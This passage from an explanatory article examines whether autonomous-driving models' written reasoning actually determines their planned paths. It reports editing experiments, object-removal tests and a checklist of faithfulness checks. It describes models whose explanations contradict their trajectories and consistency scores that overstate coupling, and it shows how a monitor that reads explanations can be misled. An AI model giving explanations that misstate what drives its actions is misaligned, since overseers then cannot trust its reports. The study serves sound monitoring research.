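There is more research on passengers. In a 2020 survey cited by Marcu and colleagues, 60% of participants said they would trust autonomous vehicles more if they understood them better. Participants were predicting their own reactions, and more trust isn't always good. *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes the aim as calibration, which means matching trust to how trustworthy the system is, so too much trust is as much a failure as too little.

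Kaufman and Kirsh (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, tested how wrong explanations affected 232 people in a simulated driving study. Errors made participants less comfortable relying on the car, less confident in its ability and less satisfied with the explanations. Participants also rated the car's driving as worse, although the driving was identical. These effects grew with the seriousness of the error and the potential harm. Passengers can evidently notice such errors, and *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025) points out that basic driving knowledge may be enough to do so, whereas judging an explanation of a medical diagnosis takes an expert.

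The passengers were right to give lower ratings if a wrong explanation reveals a mistake that could affect the car's next manoeuvre, but if the text has little to do with the path, they marked the car down for a fault that doesn't affect its driving. Kaufman and Kirsh kept the driving identical, so their experiment can't show whether explanations help people tell a safe car from an unsafe one, or whether a convincing explanation would make them trust a car that drives badly.

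## Testing whether the trajectory follows the explanation

A wrong explanation is a sign of dangerous driving only if the planned path depends on that explanation or shares its mistake. In October 2026, Manalu and colleagues tested for dependence by editing the reasoning of four published models (AutoVLA, ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo 1.5) and measuring how far the path moved. Song and colleagues did not measure this in their swap test on DriveMind.

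### Editing the model's own reasoning

The experiment only makes sense if the text can reach the part of the model that plans. Manalu and colleagues left out OmniDrive, for example, because its planning head doesn't depend on the reasoning it writes. For each scene, the procedure is:

1. Run the model normally and save its reasoning and its path.
2. Insert the saved reasoning unedited and plan again with the same random seed, to check that the insertion works.
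3. Have a language model classify the stated decision by speed (stop, slow down, keep speed or accelerate) and direction (left, straight or right). Choose a false decision that differs in speed, direction or both.
4. Make the five edits in the table below, and also a paraphrase that keeps the meaning.
5. Plan a path from each version with the same images, ego history, instructions, seed and settings.
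6. Measure the ADE and FDE between each new path and the original one.
7. Blank the camera images and measure how far the path moves, for comparison.

The researchers averaged the results over three seeds. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the paraphrases and the false decisions, and a model from a different family, Qwen3.5 9B, classified the decisions. The examples assume that the model originally wrote "Nudge left because a stopped truck blocks part of the lane."

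| Edit | Text after the edit | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | Nothing | Whether the model needs any text |
| Fill | Dots, with the same number of tokens | Whether it needs words or just something in their place |
| Negate | "The lane is clear, so there is no need to move over." | A false decision from a fixed template |
| Rewrite | "Nudge right because a stopped truck blocks part of the lane." | A false decision in the model's own style |
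| Swap | "Stop because the light ahead is red." | A real decision from another scene |

ADE and FDE usually measure error against a recording, but here they measure the distance $D$ between two paths from the same model. Any change of wording can shift a language model's output a little, so the researchers subtract the shift that the paraphrase causes:

$$\text{effect}=D(\text{edited},\text{original})-D(\text{paraphrased},\text{original})$$

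If a rewrite moves the path by 0.80 m and the paraphrase moves it by 0.16 m, the effect of the changed meaning is 0.64 m. For Alpamayo 1.5, the measured average effect of rewriting the decision was 0.639 m. Blanking the cameras moved the same model's path by 3.28 m, so the rewrite had 19% of the effect of removing the images.

### Missing text and changed meaning

The table gives the average effects in metres of ADE. The DriveLM set has 799 scenes from nuScenes, and the other set has 349 events from NVIDIA's public driving data.

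| Model and test set | Delete | Fill | Swap | Rewrite | Negate | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.450 | 0.393 | 0.012 | 0.196 | 0.016 | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.178 | 0.194 | 0.022 | −0.018 | 0.107 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, NVIDIA data | 0.667 | 0.440 | 0.112 | 0.261 | 0.037 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1, NVIDIA data | 0.219 | 0.027 | 0.070 | 0.483 | 0.101 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo 1.5, NVIDIA data | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.475 | 0.639 | 0.600 | 3.28 |

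The paths planned by AutoVLA and ORION change more when the text is missing than when its meaning changes. On average, deleting the text or replacing it with dots had 16% of the effect of blanking the cameras, while the three false decisions had 3%. The negative value for ORION means a false decision moved its path slightly less than a harmless paraphrase did.

Part of this pattern may come from how the edits work. Zhou and colleagues trained AutoVLA to skip reasoning only after a fixed phrase, so it hasn't learned to handle an empty space or a row of dots in place of the reasoning. Inserting that phrase would be a fairer way to delete the reasoning. The false decisions also replace only part of the text. In AutoVLA, they replace the block that explains the action, and in ORION, they replace the justification that follows the recommended action. If ORION's original recommendation stays in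 place, the planned path may well stay the same.

Alpamayo 1.5 clearly reacts to the meaning of its reasoning text, since each of the three false decisions moved the path 14 to 19% as much as blanking the cameras did. But deleting the reasoning moved the path no more than paraphrasing it did. The model's own reasoning is therefore probably redundant in most of these scenes, because the images and recent motion apparently lead to much the same path without it. The path still depends on the text, though, since false text can shift it. The effect of false text also suggests that *CausalDriveBench*'s test at a green light, where Alpamayo 1.5 ignored false reasons, isn't typical of the model.

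Alpamayo-R1 is harder to classify. Rewriting its decision had 15% of the effect of blanking the cameras, but swapping or negating the decision had only 2 to 3%. If the trajectory followed the meaning of the text, all three edits should have had a substantial effect.

Alpamayo 1.5's greater sensitivity could come from its consistency reward or from its ability to follow written commands such as "turn left in 200m", since learning to follow commands could make a model more responsive to text in general. Manalu and colleagues describe the two Alpamayo models as differing only in the reinforcement learning that version 1.5 received, which would make the reward a likely cause, but NVIDIA also added command following to that version. The study doesn't cover the newer Alpamayo 2 Super.

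### Should a good driver ignore false text?

A small response to false text isn't necessarily a fault. If the cameras show a truck on the right and the text puts it on the left, a safe model should rely on the cameras. Alpamayo 1.5's stronger response could even be a weakness, because an invented hazard in its reasoning might make the car swerve.

This objection is right about safety, and it means a small average effect can't show that the text never affects the path. The images might determine the path in most scenes and the text in the rest. Testing this requires scenes where more than one manoeuvre is safe. For example, if a truck has stopped ahead and there is a large gap in the oncoming traffic, the car can wait or pass. Both "wait" and "pass" are consistent with the camera images, so a path that follows the text should change with it.

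Researchers already use such scenes to test whether models obey instructions. *Language2Drive* (2026) pairs two feasible manoeuvres in the same scene, words each request in several ways and scores the resulting paths as a pair. *Instructions Before Actions* (2026) freezes the camera frames and ego history 15, 5 and 0 m before the stop line at a junction, then requests each legal manoeuvre. It also runs the model without an instruction to find its default plan. The same scenes would work for testing edited reasoning if the planned path is long enough. A car 15 m from the line and moving at 5 m/s takes three seconds to reach it, so a three-second path may not show a turn.

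Ordinary training does little to teach a model how to weigh text against images. *Cartender* (2026) points out that a model that ignores instructions and one that always obeys them fit recorded drives equally well, because the recorded instruction always matches the recorded path. The same applies to reasoning traces in supervised fine-tuning. To address this, *Cartender* uses a vision-language model to propose other paths for each recording, with an instruction for each, and treats instructions that the scene rules out as negative examples. When tested on pairs of different instructions for the same scene, the resulting model followed both in 57% of pairs, more than twice the rate of the same backbone trained only on matching instructions.

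*Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026), an experiment with a simulated robot arm, supports the idea that text matters most when the images leave the choice open. Corrupting the robot's reasoning hurt performance most in tasks where only language specified the goal. When the researchers corrupted the instruction in those tasks, inserting the reasoning that the robot would have written for the correct instruction recovered 47.8 percentage points of the lost success rate.

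That second test is useful because it measures whether correct text fixes a wrong action, while a test with false text only measures whether the action can be disrupted. The DriveMA experiment is close to such a test for driving. Supplying correct decisions produced a large gain, which shows that those models' paths depended heavily on the text. The weak coupling found in particular models and scenes is therefore not a general property of driving models that reason.

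### How large is 19 per cent?

The text's effects look small next to those of blanking the cameras, partly because blanking is an extreme change. A model has probably never been trained on blank images, so it may plan an absurd path, and a more absurd path makes the text's share look smaller.

Rewriting the decision moved the end of Alpamayo 1.5's path by 2.1 m more than a paraphrase did, which is over half the width of a typical lane.

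The average of 0.639 m also doesn't show how closely the path follows the text, because the expected change depends on the decision. A car that nudges half a metre to the right instead of half a metre to the left changes its path by at most 1 m. If a car travelling at 10 m/s brakes steadily to a stop over 6.4 seconds instead of keeping its speed, the ADE between the two paths is about 11 m. So 0.639 m could be nearly all of the expected change in a set of nudges, but only 6% of it in a set of stops. It could also come from very large changes in a few scenes and none in the rest. Manalu and colleagues don't break their results down by manoeuvre.

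The measure also doesn't account for the direction of the change. A path that moves 0.6 m to the left counts the same whether the false text specified "left" or "right". The share of scenes in which the new path follows the inserted decision would be more informative.

None of this affects comparisons between edits to the same model, because they are measured against the same reference. Deleting the explanation still changes AutoVLA's trajectory more than inserting a false decision does, and the opposite is still true for Alpamayo 1.5. The blank-camera comparison can't establish whether 19% should count as weak.

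### Removing the object from the images

Editing the stated decision tests whether the path follows what the text says the car will do, but it doesn't test the stated reason. If the text says "nudge left because a stopped truck blocks part of the lane", the most direct way to test the reason is to remove the truck from the images.

Manalu and colleagues removed objects that the models had named in their reasoning from the camera images. One program extracted the object's name from the reasoning, another located the object in the first frame where it was visible, and others traced its outline through the remaining frames of every camera. People corrected the outlines. An image editor called ObjectClear then filled the area with plausible background and removed shadows, reflections and glare, which could otherwise reveal the object. Five annotators rated its results 4.61 out of 5 on average,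 compared with 3.65 for the next-best method. After excluding failed edits, the researchers had 157 objects for Alpamayo 1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA.

Each model then wrote new reasoning and planned a new path from the edited images. The new reasoning no longer described the removed object as present. This is good evidence that the models' descriptions depend on what the cameras show.

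The paths didn't always match the new explanations. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5's original explanation was that the car would nudge right because a stopped truck blocked the left side of the lane. Without the truck, the explanation was that the car would nudge left because a vehicle was entering from the right, but the planned path stayed almost the same. One path can't nudge both right and left, so at least one explanation was wrong about the car's plan. The paper doesn't report how often this happened or how far the paths moved on average.

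An unchanged path isn't always evidence against the explanation, because the edit doesn't alter the ego history. If the car has already started to move around the truck, that history still contains the movement. Using keyframes from just before the reaction would reduce this problem.

If the path changes when the object cited in the explanation is removed, that alone doesn't show that the path follows the explanation. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* reports that hiding irrelevant objects changed models' decisions about as often as hiding the actual causes, whereas people changed their decisions only when the cause was hidden. An experimenter should therefore also remove an irrelevant object of similar size, such as a parked car on the far side of the road, and check that the path changes less than it does when the cited object is removed.

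Even if the text and the path both change correctly, the images may have changed each of them separately. Combining the two kinds of edit can test this. For example, removing the truck from the images might move the path by 1.5 m when the model writes new reasoning. The experimenter then plans from the edited images again, but inserts the old reasoning about the truck. If the path still moves by 1.4 m, nearly all of the change came directly from the images.

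### Stated direction and planned direction

In the simplest test, which involves no edits, Manalu and colleagues took every output that stated a move to the left or right and checked which side of the car's starting line the path ended on. The last column gives the sideways distance between the median end points of the "left" and "right" paths.

| Model and test set | Direction matches | Rate | Distance between medians |
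|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 | 93% | 7.06 m |
| AutoVLA, NVIDIA data | 66 of 74 | 89% | – |
| Alpamayo 1.5, NVIDIA data | 71 of 155 | 46% | 0.01 m |
| Alpamayo-R1, NVIDIA data | 59 of 121 | 49% | 0.27 m |

For both Alpamayo models, the trajectory matches the explanation no more often than chance. The ranking is the reverse of what the editing test would suggest, since AutoVLA's trajectory responds weakly to changes in the explanation's meaning but nearly always matches the explanation.

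AutoVLA's high agreement between text and path isn't evidence that the path follows from the text, because both can follow the route command, such as "Turn Left", that the model receives before it writes anything. On nuScenes, the command may also reveal the direction of the path on a bend without a junction. Zhai and colleagues describe the common practice of setting it to left or right whenever the recorded car will move more than 2 m sideways in the next three seconds. *GridDriver* (2026) avoids this by labelling such bends "Follow the road".

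The low agreement of the Alpamayo models may also be misleading, because the side on which a path ends depends on the shape of the road. At 10 m/s, a car travels 64 m in 6.4 seconds. If it stays in its lane on a gentle left-hand bend with a radius of 700 m, it ends up about $64^2/(2\times700)=2.9$ m to the left. If the model correctly nudges half a metre to the right, the path still ends 2.4 m to the left, and the test counts this as a contradiction. A nudge that returns to the lane centre before the path ends does not change the end point.

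Differences in road shape could also hide a real difference between the medians. If the end points typically varied by 5 m from scene to scene, then with about 78 scenes for each direction, the difference between the two medians would have a standard error of about 1 m. Half-metre nudges to the left and right would separate the medians by only 1 m, so they could easily be missed. AutoVLA's 7 m separation suggests that its stated directions are mostly turns and larger bends, which are much easier to detect.

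The result for the Alpamayo models is therefore weak evidence that they contradict themselves, although the scene with the removed truck shows that they sometimes do. A better test would measure the largest sideways movement relative to the lane centre. If no map is available, the experimenter could compare the path with one that the same model plans after "keep lane".

### Why a consistency score can still be high

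An unedited explanation and its trajectory can match simply because both come from the same images. So although NVIDIA's rule-based consistency score reached 0.85 after reinforcement learning, these tests may not show strong coupling.

Easy scenes can also inflate a consistency score. Suppose a model plans 100 paths. In 80 it writes "keep lane" and does so. In the other 20 it writes "left" or "right", and the path matches half the time. Its consistency is 90%, even though its stated turn directions match the path no more often than chance. Manalu and colleagues excluded outputs classified as straight, which is one reason their agreement rates can be much lower.

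A high score may also mean that the model has learned to fit its text to the path, or the score may apply only to the trajectory tokens used in training and not to the path the action expert produces.

### A checklist for claims of faithfulness

A model can pass any of these tests for the wrong reason, so a developer who claims an explanation is faithful should report several. Tang and colleagues suggest two basic requirements. Removing a critical object from the reasoning should change the path predictably, and the path should not change when irrelevant text does. The last column describes what a failure means for a person or program that monitors the car by reading its explanations.

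| Check | Result that supports the claim | What a failure means for monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Trace how the text reaches the planner | The path can depend on the text | The text is only a commentary, so monitor the path directly |
| Paraphrase the reasoning | The path hardly moves | The same message can come with different paths, so its meaning is a poor guide |
| Change the decision where both manoeuvres are safe | The path carries out the new decision | Correcting the text won't correct the car |
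| Change the stated cause but keep the decision | The path changes where the cause should matter, such as more room for a cyclist than for a truck | The text may predict the manoeuvre, but investigators can't rely on the reason it gives |
| Remove the named object from the images, then an irrelevant one | The text and path both respond to the named object, and the path responds much less to the other | If only the text changes, the object probably didn't cause the manoeuvre. If only the path changes, the text can hide a cause |
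| Compare unedited text and path, leaving out "keep lane" | The stated manoeuvre matches the path relative to the lane | An alarm for mismatches will sound too often to be useful |
| Repeat the checks in rare scenes, using the path the car will follow | The results hold | The text may fail as a warning when it matters most |

None of the four models has passed every test on the list. The edits in the October study change the decision, and sometimes the cause too, so they can't show whether changing only the cause would change the path.

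A model that fails some of these checks can still produce text that helps engineers find perception errors. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) proposes checking the reasoning against the trajectory while the car drives, because rewarding agreement between the two in training doesn't guarantee reliable reasoning on the road.

A monitor that checks whether the trajectory matches the explanation would catch a model that writes "stop" but plans to accelerate. It would miss a model that fails to detect a stopped truck, writes that the road is clear and plans to drive straight on, because the explanation and trajectory agree. To catch that error, the monitor needs its own way of detecting the truck.
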